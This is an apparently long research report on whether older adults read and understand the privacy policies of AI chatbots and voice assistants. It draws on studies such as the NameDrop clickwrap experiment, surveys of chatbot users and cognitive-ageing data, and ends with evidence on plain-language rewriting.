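Samsung was the only manufacturer in the study with a policy that clearly dealt with the app on its own. Even after close reading, Heino and colleagues had trouble deciding whether a page about "our services" included the device on the kitchen counter. They were not studying older people, and only a few of the products had a voice assistant, but their finding applies to anyone who has to make the same decision.

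It can be even harder to tell which privacy rules apply to products for older people. *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers*, from the data protection non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on a review of 50 products in this market, which ranges from fall detectors to chatbots. It warns of the risks when HIPAA does not cover such products and a changing mixture of consumer privacy rules and new AI laws applies instead. An older person who knows that a doctor's surgery must keep medical information confidential could reasonably expect the same of a device that reminds them to take their tablets, and so have little reason to look for a separate policy from the manufacturer.

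Some researchers have studied these documents with older people in mind. In an MIT master's thesis, *Data Privacy Communications in Smart Home Technology for Older Adults*, Vaidya (2023) evaluated privacy policies and user agreements for smart home devices, collected older adults' views on data privacy, and drew up design guidelines, then evaluated those guidelines in face-to-face interviews. *Older Adults and Smart Home Devices* (Maddock, Murad and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal critique of the terms of service and privacy policies for voice-activated devices.

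### Finding the answer inside it

Once a person has the right document, its length becomes a problem. A set of 30 smart-home documents from the early 2020s (24 device policies and six policies and terms from platform providers) ranged from 9 to 49 pages. Few had an accessible, readable layout. A reader who wants one fact needs a way to skip to the page that contains it.

Headings help if they resemble the reader's question. Google does this quite well in its Gemini privacy hub, which has a table of contents and uses questions as headings. One begins "Who has access to my chats", which is close to what the woman with the tablets wants to know. Google states in at least five places on the page that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, so someone reading about deletion, feedback or human review has a fair chance of seeing it. However, the repetition makes a long page longer.

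Searching within the page works only for people who know the feature exists and can guess the company's vocabulary. Google calls the people who read chats "human reviewers", so a user who searches for "staff" may find nothing and conclude that no one reads them. Vocabulary also confused a participant in the study by Bonilla and Martin-Hammond, who came across "crash reports" in Google's guide and did not know what they were, or whether a voice assistant could crash like a computer. Another participant said that she had once accidentally cleared stored data on her phone and had never managed to find the same screen again. Both women wanted better instructions. The first asked for pictures of each step, partly because she had poor eyesight.

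Sometimes the documents don't give a clear answer. King and colleagues recorded whether each of six developers used each of eight possible sources of training data, such as chats, uploaded documents and user feedback. They marked 22 of the 48 entries "Not Specified", meaning that the documents did not address the matter or were ambiguous. Amazon accounted for eight of the 22, but the other five developers left gaps as well. The researchers were trained readers using a coding scheme, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. An older user who couldn't find an answer might well blame their own reading, even though the documents were silent or unclear in nearly half the cases.

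Even researchers working from 28 documents gave inconsistent answers about whether OpenAI may train on uploaded files. King and colleagues write in the text that it may, but their table lists uploaded documents as "Not Specified". This may be a simple slip, but someone would want to know the answer before uploading a hospital letter.

Retention periods are especially hard to look up because they may depend on choices the user has already made. In February, Christakis found that Anthropic kept Claude chats on its internal systems for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days if not. Deleting a conversation overrode the five-year period. If Anthropic's automatic safety checks had flagged a conversation, the company could keep it for two years and the scores from those checks for seven. A user who asks how long their chats are kept probably expects one number, but to find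 the right one they would need to know their training setting and whether the checks had flagged the conversation, and they would have no obvious way to find out about the flag.

Anthropic at least published specific retention periods. Almost all the smart-home policies that Heino and colleagues read said the company kept data for "as long as necessary". Only one, for a set of radiator thermostats, gave fully adequate information about retention periods. In the other policies, a reader could find the right heading and still not learn how long the company kept their data.

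### When a relative sets up the product

All of this assumes that the person using the assistant dealt with the company themselves. Of the seven people in the study by Bonilla and Martin-Hammond, most had received the device as a present from relatives, and only one had chosen to buy it for herself. The paper doesn't report who set up the devices. If the relatives did, they were the ones who saw any links to the privacy policy, and the older person first encountered the speaker when it was already switched on.

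Chatbot companies also tend to put their most visible notices at the start. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025, it showed existing users the new setting on a screen that asked them to accept its revised terms, and it shows new users the choice when they sign up. Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs among the five services, but the person at the screen that day may not be the person who uses the account. If a son creates his mother's account, he chooses whether her chats are used for training, which also determines whether they are stored for 30 days or up to five years. She could change the setting later, but only if she learned that it exists. Emails about later changes go to the address on the account, which may be his.

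The best figures on how often relatives are in this position come from two surveys that Wrigley reported for the Future of Privacy Forum. 65% of caregivers held at least some of an older person's logins, but 68.8% of a separate sample of older adults said they shared none.

The 65% figure is a reasonable description of people who help older adults set up technology, but it doesn't measure what share of older adults have a relative with access to their accounts. The pollsters found the caregivers by asking 4,929 people whether they helped, supported or cared for someone over 55, "such as by helping set up new technology". That question was bound to bring in many people who set up other people's devices, and they are the people most likely to know the passwords. To measure the share of older adults whose relatives have access, a survey would have to recruit pairs, such as a mother and the daughter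 who helps her, and ask both about the same account.

Wrigley reports that about 79% of the older adults rejected the idea of a caregiver consenting on their behalf, but the questionnaire at the back of the report doesn't ask whether they would accept this. It asks whether a helper or caregiver has ever given consent for them when setting up a device, account or app. If the 79% are the people who answered "no", they were describing what they believed had happened, and some of them may not object to a caregiver doing so. Others may be mistaken, because someone who didn't know that their son had clicked "agree" for them would also answer "no".

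The figure on changes of mind has a similar problem. Wrigley reports that 74.6% of caregivers said the older person had never asked to reverse a decision to allow monitoring, and suggests that this probably reflects a lasting loss of control over personal data. But the question was about consent to data sharing on any device or app, and did not mention monitoring. Some of the older people may have been content with the decision, while others may never have known that anyone had consented for them. The survey can't separate these groups, and only the second would support Wrigley's interpretation.

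The survey also asked caregivers how often they read the privacy policy when they set up a device or app for an older person, but Wrigley does not report the result. That result would matter most here because if a relative doesn't read the policy, nobody in the family has seen the main points or can pass them on.

A relative with the login can find much of the information for an older person. OpenAI applies a signed-in user's training setting to their account on both web and mobile, so a daughter could turn it off for her mother from her own phone in under a minute. The daughter could also leave it on because she had never heard of it, or turn it back on by mistake. In each case, the mother would probably find out only if her daughter told her or she opened the same menu herself.

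## Do older adults read and understand what they accept?

Most older adults do not read privacy policies before they accept them. In an experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, more than three-quarters agreed to a privacy policy without opening it, and most of those who opened it left within a minute. It is harder to say what older users understand, because researchers have asked about their worries and how they think their devices work, but have seldom tested them on a policy they had just read.

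### A sign-up page for a company that did not exist

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) describe the experiment in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*. In June 2017, they recruited adults aged 50 to 86 through a paid online panel and asked them to sign up for NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented, and review it before its supposed launch. They designed its front page to look like that of a LinkedIn competitor, with photographs of older people, and adapted its policies from LinkedIn's.

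Participants then chose between two buttons. One was labeled "Sign Up!" and included a notice that clicking it meant agreeing to the privacy policy. This is a clickwrap, a button that records agreement to a linked document without requiring the user to open it. The other button opened the policy. Of the 500 participants, 388 (77.6%) signed up without opening the policy.

The other 112 participants opened a document of 7,727 words, which takes most adults between 26 and 44 minutes to read. They spent an average of 70 seconds on it, but one person who kept the page open for 27 minutes raised that average by about 15 seconds. The median was 24 seconds, long enough to read about 100 words. All 500 participants then had to go through the 4,741-word terms of service, and half spent 32 seconds or less doing so.

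Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had planted alarming clauses in both documents. The privacy policy let NameDrop switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time without further warning. It also let the company share data with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and with firms that help decide who gets jobs, loans and insurance. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. The policy was accepted by 457 people (91.4%) and the terms by 417 (83.4%). When the researchers asked participants about their concerns, one person mentioned the camera and microphone, four mentioned the organs and nobody mentioned the NSA.

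Of the 457 older adults who accepted the policy, 388 had never opened it, so the 91.4% acceptance rate doesn't show that they saw these clauses and didn't mind them. Of the 112 who did open it, 43 (38%) refused it. Those 43 had not spent significantly more or less time on it than the people who accepted, so it isn't clear why they refused.

The number of people who noticed the clauses is also uncertain. Participants described their concerns in their own words, so someone who took the kidney clause for a joke may not have mentioned it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch infer that 496 of the 500 probably missed that clause. That estimate may be somewhat high, though few people could have read far in half a minute.

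The survey setting could have made participants less likely to read the policy, because they knew the survey was academic research, they could have their accounts deleted afterwards, and the survey continued whatever they chose, so agreeing carried little risk. It could also have made them more likely to read it, because the option to read was as prominent as the option to skip, whereas real sign-up pages often have a large button and a small link. People may open policies even less often in ordinary life. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite research on more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007, of whom fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

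The sample is a bigger problem for conclusions about people in their seventies and eighties. The mean age was 58.7, so the 74-year-old with the new blood pressure tablets would have been among the oldest participants. The fieldwork is more than nine years old and predates ChatGPT, although the average participant would now be about 68. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also concede that a professional networking site may not have mattered much to this age group. People might take more care with a service they will use to discuss their health.

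Younger adults also skip privacy policies. In an earlier version of the experiment with 543 undergraduates, 74% skipped the policy, which is close enough to the rate among older adults that chance could explain the difference. The undergraduates who opened the policy spent an average of 76 seconds on it, and the median was 14 seconds.

### What people say they read

Surveys give a more favorable picture. In 2019, 65% of US adults aged 50 and over told Pew Research Center that they ever read privacy policies, compared with 56% of younger adults. These figures include people who read them only occasionally. Among all adults, only 9% said they always read a policy before agreeing to it, and 13% said they often did. Of those who ever read one, 22% said they read it to the end. In Dark Reading's *Americans fed up with lack of data privacy*, Pew's Lee Rainie called the 22% figure a "high-water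 mark" because Pew doesn't check people's answers.

People can greatly exaggerate how much they read. In another part of the same survey, the NameDrop participants reported spending more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up. Most of them never opened NameDrop's policy, and those who did averaged 70 seconds on it. One participant wrote, "I read everything before I join." Many had probably joined Facebook years earlier, so poor memory may account for some of the gap.

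Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's second contrast is less convincing. While 77.6% of participants skipped NameDrop's privacy policy, only 48.4% said they often or sometimes click "join" without reading. But the second figure describes a habit with terms of service, not a single decision about a privacy policy. Someone who normally reads the terms might still not bother in a survey.

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and 24% said they had read its privacy policy or terms of use. The researchers point out that another UK study found that fewer than 1% of people clicked through to privacy policies. They suggest that some of their participants may have been thinking of help pages or simplified notices.

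Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 US chatbot users how strongly they agreed that they review the privacy policy or terms of service. The average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Age had no significant effect on the answers, but only 18 participants were 55 or over, so a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, which probably favoured people comfortable online.

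One recent survey conflicts with Pew's finding about age. In *Who Trades Privacy for Convenience?*, Di Nallo, Mishra and Chu (2026) asked 881 Canadian users of smart-home devices whether they had read the terms and conditions "in detail". People aged 60 and over were less likely to say yes than people in their thirties. The wording may explain much of the disagreement, since someone who skims every policy could truthfully tell Pew that they read policies but answer no to this question.

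The size of the Canadian result is also hard to believe. The coefficient of −4.22 implies that the odds for the older group were about 68 times lower, and the published abstract gives no percentages to check this against. The analysis also treated "yes", "no" and "not sure" as ranked answers, although "not sure" has no obvious place in that ranking.

### What older users think happens to their data

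In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) studied five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone and belonged to senior centres in New York City. Each had an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, at home for at least five weeks. Then, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a researcher interviewed them by phone or video about privacy.

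The interviews used cards based on contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor, but not an advertiser, to learn about their symptoms. The cards named a sender, a recipient, a type of data and a condition, and the participant judged whether that movement of data was appropriate. The interviewer might ask whether Amazon should receive the times when someone used Alexa, and then whether the answer would change if this helped Amazon improve the product.

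All five participants were unsure who could access their data. When they saw the card for an Amazon employee, they tended to think of a warehouse worker or delivery driver, and none thought of someone who develops or monitors Alexa. One woman was sure Amazon would know what she bought but believed its staff could not hear her at home.

Participants also had trouble telling Alexa apart from other companies' apps that run on it. One woman blamed Alexa when the free version of Spotify could not play the song she asked for. A privacy policy that refers to "third-party services" will make little sense to a reader who doesn't know that Alexa runs other companies' apps.

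All five thought it appropriate for their doctor to receive their answers to a health questionnaire, and none thought Amazon should receive them. Yet four of the five accepted that Amazon could receive the questions they asked Alexa, which could easily contain the same health information, for example if they asked what causes dizziness.

Some worries came up only when the questions became specific. An 85-year-old woman first said she was at a stage where she did not care who found out what she said or did. But when she looked at the cards, she rejected almost every data transfer except the one that sent her questionnaire to her doctor.

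Cuadra and colleagues conclude that the participants lacked the understanding they needed to consent properly. This seems right, but the researchers somewhat overstate the participants' confusion about Amazon by describing it as a belief that the company only delivers goods. One participant thought Amazon had something to do with where Alexa keeps information, and feared the company was learning too much about her. Another thought his data was on the researcher's computer, which was partly true, because the researchers could see the devices' usage logs. The researchers had also supplied the speakers and set up the Amazon accounts, so people who buy an Echo from Amazon and sign in with their own account may find its connection to the company more obvious.

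In *The Privacy of Voice-Enabled Smart Home Technologies for Older Adults*, Murad, Munteanu and colleagues (2026) walked 12 people aged 70 to 90 through several Alexa devices, including a door lock and a security camera, in two-hour sessions. Participants tended to think of these devices as similar to computers, tablets or phones, so they may have underestimated how much an always-on microphone can collect. They generally felt their data was "not important to anyone", apart from financial information. The seven older adults Bonilla and Martin-Hammond interviewed were more worried.

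### What chatbot users know about training

The figure that only 7% of chatbot users have opted out of model training comes from the UK survey by Malki and colleagues. It represents 15 people out of 211. Only 61 participants knew that they could opt out, and about three-quarters of those had not done so. (The paper gives this as 41 out of 61, but its other figures imply 46.)

Malki and colleagues also showed participants an invented settings screen and asked what opting out would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data for training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% believed that the model would also lose what it had learned from them. The question had three possible answers, so some of the 54% were probably guessing.

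Participants also overestimated what deleting their chat history does. About 76% thought it would erase the history permanently and at once, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days. About 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from those chats immediately or within days.

The survey offers little evidence about older adults, because 72% of participants were between 18 and 45. Those over 45 were less likely than participants aged 25 to 34 to have heard that a model could retain information after the user deleted the original. People aged 35 to 44 were more likely to have opted out than those aged 25 to 34, but the sample included only 15 opt-outs, so any age comparison of them depends on very few people.

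A larger survey had far more older chatbot users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least weekly, including 243 aged 55 or over, in June and July 2024. In the whole sample, 54% did not know whether companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% thought that companies did not. Asked about opting out, 76.5% were unsure whether they could, and only 14% knew that they could. The paper does not report these answers by age, although 243 older users would be enough for a useful comparison.

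The two surveys differ widely in how many people knew about training. Grosse and Ebert put the share at 36%, while 76% of participants in the survey by Malki and colleagues had heard of companies training on chats. Malki's team explained model training at the start and then asked whether participants had heard of it before. The team suspects that many had only a vague idea of companies using data to improve an app.

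### Concern, knowledge and comprehension

Researchers often don't distinguish between concern about privacy, knowledge of how a system works, and understanding of a particular policy. The woman with the tablets may feel uneasy about having typed her husband's diagnosis, and she may know, perhaps from a newspaper, that people at the company can sometimes read chats. Neither her concern nor her knowledge would show whether she understood OpenAI's policy.

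In *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems*, Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2021) surveyed 55 patients with a mean age of 73, just over half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Most believed that voice assistants used data with consent (71%) and stored it properly (67%), yet 71% wanted new privacy regulations. These opinions don't show whether the patients knew what a voice assistant records.

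A wrong answer can also be hard to interpret. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 10% of participants said their data would still be used for training after they opted out. Some may have misunderstood the setting, but others may have understood it and not believed the company. A comprehension test therefore has to separate what readers think the document states from what they think the company will do.

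| Study | Older participants | Product | Concern | Knowledge of the system | Comprehension of a real AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch | 500 aged 50–86 | Fictitious social network | Yes | No | No |
| Cuadra and colleagues | 5 aged 62–85 | Amazon Echo Show | Yes | Yes | No |
| Murad and colleagues | 12 aged 70–90 | Alexa devices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spangler and colleagues | 55, mean age 73 | Voice assistants | Yes | No | No |
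| Grosse and Ebert | 243 aged 55+ | Chatbots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malki and colleagues | 59 over 45 | Chatbots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gumusel and colleagues | 18 aged 55+ | Chatbots | Yes | No | No |

We found no study that tests older and younger adults on a real AI assistant's privacy policy, though one may exist. The basic experiment would be fairly simple, because researchers could ask both groups the same questions about the same passage. Until someone does this, claims that older adults understand AI policies less well than younger adults will rest on indirect evidence.

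### Why people agree without reading

Some older adults know what can happen when people agree without reading. One participant in *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults and Their Preferences* worries that people who "just click through" don't realise what rights they are signing away. Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their actions the privacy paradox.

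Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch present their results as two examples of the privacy paradox, in which people worry about privacy but behave carelessly. Both examples compare what people said they did with what they did, so they show that people misreport their reading, not that worried people are careless. The same paper cites a meta-analysis that found people with greater privacy concerns shared less and protected themselves more.

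Indifference is the simplest explanation for not reading, and some evidence supports it. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, about 74% of participants were only slightly or not at all concerned about companies training on chats. But apparent indifference can disappear when the questions become concrete, as it did for the 85-year-old woman with the cards. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive.

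Other people care about their privacy but see no point in resisting. *Data Privacy Concerns Using mHealth Apps and Smart Speakers* reports interviews with mature adults, including ten about smart speakers. Eight of those ten people were concerned about data protection, and six were resigned to accepting the terms if they wanted to use the services. One chatbot user in the survey by Malki and colleagues felt that even avoiding the apps would not help, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point".

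Di Nallo and colleagues attribute the older Canadians' answers about reading the terms to this kind of cynicism. They may be right, but the three questions they analysed were about home safety, trading privacy for convenience, and reading the terms. None of them measured whether people had given up on protecting their privacy.

Skipping the policy may also be sensible. Users can't negotiate the terms, and someone who spends half an hour reading them usually still has to accept them or go without the service. In 2023, 61% of US adults told Pew Research Center that privacy policies were ineffective at explaining how companies use data, and 69% saw them as something to get past. Participants in the NameDrop experiment gave similar reasons, writing that policies were too long or too hard to understand, or that they were in a hurry to sign up.

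This is a good reason to skip most policies, but a weaker one for skipping those of AI assistants. Their privacy documents describe choices that users can still make after signing up, such as turning off training on their data, and the default often favours the company. People also need to know roughly what a policy contains before they can decide whether to read it. More than half of the weekly chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know that companies might train on their data, so they could not have considered this when deciding.

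A lack of time to read cannot be the whole explanation either. About 46 people in the survey by Malki and colleagues already knew about the opt-out but had not used it. Malki and colleagues do not report asking them why. These people may not have objected to training, or they may not have trusted the setting. Some may have feared losing their chat history, which earlier interview studies identified as a reason for not opting out.

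## Is the difficulty due to age or to the documents?

Most of the difficulty comes from the documents. A typical chatbot policy is probably too hard for most people of 30 as well as most people of 60. Ageing makes parts of the task harder, moderately in the sixties and much more after 80. The evidence for this comes from tests of general abilities, none of which used an AI policy.

### What changes with age

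*Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 1,660 people aged 20 to 90 on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used intelligence test. They were part of a cross-section of Americans on whom the publisher tried out the latest edition in 2023. A score of 100 is the average for people aged 25 to 34, and about two-thirds of any age group score within 15 points of that group's average. The researchers adjusted the scores below to give every age group the same mix of education.

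| Ability | 25–29 | 55–64 | 70–74 | 85–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 100.7 | 102.9 | 100.9 | 94.1 |
| Working memory | 100.4 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 83.5 |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 99.8 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 78.1 |
| Processing speed | 102.2 | 90.9 | 86.8 | 73.2 |

Readers need working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, whenever a rule has several conditions. To work out how long Anthropic keeps a chat, they have to remember whether they allowed training while they read about deletion, and remember both when they reach the exception for chats that safety checks have flagged. The 74-year-old with the blood pressure tablets is in an age group that scores about nine points below young adults on working memory. That is a real disadvantage, but the groups overlap a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of people her age would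 score higher than the average young adult.

Processing speed falls further with age. The test measures how quickly people do simple, familiar tasks, so nobody can convert the scores into minutes per page. But each extra page takes a slower reader more time, and they may give up on a policy that a faster reader would finish. A slower reader who has no deadline and keeps going may still understand it just as well.

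Older eyes also have more trouble focusing on small type, and they lose contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell a shape from a background of similar brightness. Reading glasses help with focusing but do little for pale grey words on a white screen. A person who reads a newspaper every morning could therefore miss a grey link to the privacy policy under the message box. This is probably the easiest age-related obstacle to remove, since the company only has to make the text larger and darker.

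Hidden menus cause a different problem, because three short lines in the corner of a screen mean "menu" only to someone who has learned the symbol. Anyone else has to experiment. The closest large-scale evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, ran in 31 countries and economies in 2023. Part of it tested adaptive problem solving, which is how well people reach a goal when the method isn't obvious and the situation may change. According to the UK government's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England*, the OECD average was 262 points out of 500 at ages 25 to 34 and 233 at ages 55 to 65. In England, 31% of the older group scored at the two lowest levels, where people can manage only simple solutions with few steps, compared with 15% of the younger group. Turning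 off training on ChatGPT's website takes six clicks, so some of that 31% would probably need help.

Language skills last much longer. Verbal comprehension peaked at 103.7 at ages 45 to 54 and was still 103.5 at ages 75 to 79. Winter and colleagues' figures show verbal skills dropping after 80, although their discussion describes a steep fall in every ability from 75. A woman of 74 has probably signed a lease or a mortgage and several insurance forms, so she may recognise "affiliates" or "legal obligations" sooner than a 25-year-old would. This is a reasonable guess, but the test did not cover knowledge of contracts. Her experience would help less with a newer phrase such as "train our models".

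### Younger adults would struggle too

The OECD survey also tested people's literacy and sorted them into levels. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* describes people at Level 2 as able to find information in simple websites with several pages. Those at Level 3 can cope with dense or lengthy texts, and those at Level 4 can handle long, dense documents in which the answer often depends on conditions. Nobody has placed a chatbot's privacy policy on this scale, but finding out how long a company keeps a particular chat looks like a Level 4 task. Only about 12% of adults across the OECD score at Level 4 or above.

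The figures for England show what this would mean for two age groups.

| Literacy level needed | Aged 25–34 who reach it | Aged 55–65 who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 20% | 9% |
| Level 3 | 61% | 41% |
| Level 2 | 89% | 76% |

A policy that required Level 4 would be too hard for 91% of the older group and 80% of the younger one. Rewriting it for Level 2 would raise the share of older readers who could use it from 9% to 76%, a far bigger change than the 11-point gap between the two groups at Level 4. This calculation treats the levels as strict cut-offs, which they aren't, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

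The table also shows that simplifying a policy only as far as Level 3 would help both groups but widen the gap between them from 11 points to 20. A company that wants to know whether a clearer policy has helped older users can't rely on an average for all ages.

Some other gaps in literacy are larger than the gap between younger and older adults. Across the OECD, the average literacy score is 272 at ages 25 to 34 and 241 at ages 55 to 65, a gap of 31 points. The gap between adults with a college-level qualification and those who did not finish upper secondary school is 76 points, according to the OECD's *Proficiency in key information processing skills among adults*. Adults born in the country to native-born parents score 44 points higher than immigrants whose parents were also born abroad. In England, the average was 272 for all adults and 214 for those who gave "permanently disabled" as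 their employment status, a group which excludes disabled people who work. These categories overlap, so the gaps can't be added together.

Reading in a second language can cause much the same trouble as a weaker working memory. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* explains that fluent readers recognise words almost automatically, which leaves their working memory free for the meaning. Readers who have to work at each phrase have less capacity left. Among adults with low skills, native speakers took a median of 5.4 seconds to judge whether a sentence made sense, and non-native speakers took 7.5 seconds. A 40-year-old reading OpenAI's 61-word sentence in a second language may lose track of it just as an 80-year-old would.

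Most Americans aged 16 to 65 who read poorly are not near retirement. The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) puts 27% of this age group at Level 1 or below in English, and about three-quarters of that 27% were under 55.

### Ageing or generation?

A one-time survey can't show how much of an age gap is due to ageing. Everyone who was 60 in 2023 was born in 1962 or 1963, went to school in the same period, and was an adult before the web existed. They differ from 30-year-olds in generation as well as age, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of age and generation, because each person's birth year follows from their age.

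A single round of a survey can understate how much literacy falls as people age, as scores from England show. When England first took part in the survey, around 2012, people aged 45 to 54 averaged 271. By 2023, that generation was about 55 to 65 and averaged 259, a fall of about 12 points. The 2023 results alone show a gap of only three points between the two age groups, because people aged 45 to 54 in 2023 averaged 262, nine points lower than people of that age had scored in the first survey.

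Even comparing two surveys doesn't fully isolate the effect of ageing. Each survey tested different people, and the later scores also reflect changes between the surveys, including the pandemic and immigration. The test changed too. About a quarter of participants across all countries took the first one on paper, but everyone took the second on a tablet. The OECD's trials suggested that the results were comparable, though the tablet might still have been harder for people who rarely use a touchscreen.

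The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* makes a similar comparison but leaves out recent immigrants. Since the earlier survey, the generation aged 55 to 65 in 2023 had lost about 40 points in Korea and 11 in the Flemish part of Belgium, while the change in Denmark, Germany and Sweden was not statistically significant. If biology alone were responsible, the losses should be more alike. The OECD suggests that investment in skills can delay the decline, which is plausible, but these countries differ in many other ways.

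Age and education are also correlated. In France, 33% of adults with little education are over 55, compared with 16% of highly educated adults, so in a survey that didn't adjust for education, some of its effects would look like effects of age. Winter and colleagues adjusted for education, which changed the averages for memory and speed by less than three points at any age. But they could adjust only for how long people had studied, not for differences between what schools taught in 1950 and in 1990, or for whether someone had used a computer at work.

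Some of these differences will shrink as better-educated generations grow old. Among Americans aged 85 to 90, the share with at least a year of college rose from 31% in 2007 to 48% in 2023. Familiarity with devices is less certain to last. People who are 50 now will have decades of practice with phone menus by age 85, but companies may have replaced those menus by then.

### The oldest users

Many samples of "older adults" are mostly people in their fifties and early sixties. The average age in the NameDrop experiment was 58.7, and the OECD survey stops at 65. But most of the decline comes later. Processing speed is 11 points lower at 55 to 64 than in the late twenties, and another 18 points lower at 85 to 90. The average person at that age is slower than about 96% of people aged 25 to 34. Verbal skills, which could make up for some of this slowness in a 74-year-old, have also fallen by then.

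The true average for people over 85 may be even lower, because the test's publisher excluded anyone with a neurological condition. The exclusion may also explain why scores varied by about the same amount at every age, even though *A review of auditory processing and cognitive change during normal ageing* reports that differences between individuals grow with age.

Direct evidence on this group is scarce. In the early 2020s, 24 people aged 85 and over took part in focus groups and a 32-question survey about privacy and smart-home technology. They were reluctant to adopt newer devices because they were unsure what happened to their data, the products were poorly designed for people with impairments, and they did not know about the most advanced technology. They wanted privacy policies written in language that non-lawyers could follow.

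A 30-year-old might well make the same complaint about legal language. The other two obstacles are more likely to be worse at 85, and a clearer policy would not remove either. Someone who doesn't know what a device can do has little reason to look up its privacy policy. With 24 participants and no younger group, the research can't show how common these problems are or whether age causes them. It does suggest that findings about 58-year-olds may not apply to 88-year-olds.

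### One notice for everyone, or something extra for older users?

The literacy figures support a single, better notice. If most adults of every age can't understand a policy, the company should rewrite it for everyone, which would also help younger people with little schooling and those reading in a second language. A single text is also easier to keep accurate. OpenAI changed its promise about health conversations within months, and a separate version for older users could easily have gone out of date.

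The opposing case is that simpler notices would still leave some people out. Even a notice at Level 2 would be too hard for 24% of people aged 55 to 65 in England, and probably for a larger share of those over 80. Better wording on a website doesn't help people who can't see the screen, or who use a smart speaker and have never used a browser. They may need a printed copy, a telephone line staffed by a person, or a spoken explanation. Speech won't suit everyone, since many older people have hearing loss. Training courses are only a partial substitute. An article in Generations, a journal on ageing, reports that older adults valued computer classes, but that some thought them too difficult or of little use for privacy.

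One objection to notices designed specially for older people is that they stereotype. A "seniors' version" implies that people over 65 can't manage the ordinary one, yet the average verbal score is higher at 75 to 79 than at 25 to 29. Wales and Tjostheim (2025) point out that many people stay digitally active into their oldest years. To decide who gets the special notice, the company would also have to ask for users' ages or guess them, and so collect more personal data.

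A privacy notice written for older adults might also leave out what they need to know. For *Cross-Contextual Examination of Older Adults' Privacy Concerns, Behaviors, and Vulnerabilities*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) interviewed 43 Americans aged 65 to 89. Cybercrime was a pressing worry across the situations participants discussed, but they rarely mentioned privacy concerns about healthcare. A notice based on those worries might contain many warnings about scams but little about what happens to a user's question about dizziness.

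A company can answer most of this objection by offering help according to need rather than age. Anyone, including a blind 30-year-old, could ask for large print, a phone call or a spoken version, and nobody would have to call themselves old. But people have to know the help exists, and many probably won't, given the seven voice assistant users who had never heard of the companies' privacy guides. A maker of companion devices could put a printed page in the box, where both the older person and the relative setting up the device would see it.

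Vague wording, missing answers and rules scattered over several pages are problems at any age, because even an excellent reader can't find an answer the company hasn't published. Long texts and rules with several conditions are hard for most adults and probably harder for people in their seventies. Faint type is mainly a problem for older people, while trouble with unlabelled menus may depend as much on experience as on age. After 80, someone may face all of these problems at once, with less of the verbal skill that used to help them compensate. A company should therefore fix the policy it gives everyone first, then add other formats for people who still can't use it. A phone line would help little if the staff could only read out the same confusing policy.

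## Does plain language improve older adults' understanding?

Plain language probably helps older adults somewhat, but most of the evidence comes from medical consent forms and from readers of all ages. The most relevant experiment tested bank and insurance terms on people aged 58 to 84 and found no benefit, but it was too small to reliably detect a moderate one. In larger trials, simpler wording improved understanding by between zero and about 15 percentage points.

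### What an editor changes

A privacy policy might contain a sentence like this invented one:

> Content, which includes any text, files, images or audio that is submitted through the Services, may be utilised for the purpose of model improvement, unless an election to the contrary has been made.

A plain-language editor could give a privacy policy's section on AI training the heading "Training our AI" and write, "We use what you type, say or upload to train our AI. You can turn this off."

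The change in structure probably matters most. In the original, readers must hold "Content" in mind through 14 words of definition before they learn what happens to it. Linguists call this centre-embedding. In 2022, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson compared contracts with nine other kinds of English and tested excerpts on 184 people, according to an abstract on the legal research site beSpacific. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Gibson's department, reports that centre-embedding made the contracts harder to understand than any other feature did. Centre-embedding strains working memory, which declines with age, so older readers might gain the most from shorter, separate sentences.

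The editor also replaces rare words with common ones, such as "utilised" with "use". Law Gazette gives the example of replacing "ab initio" with "from the start".

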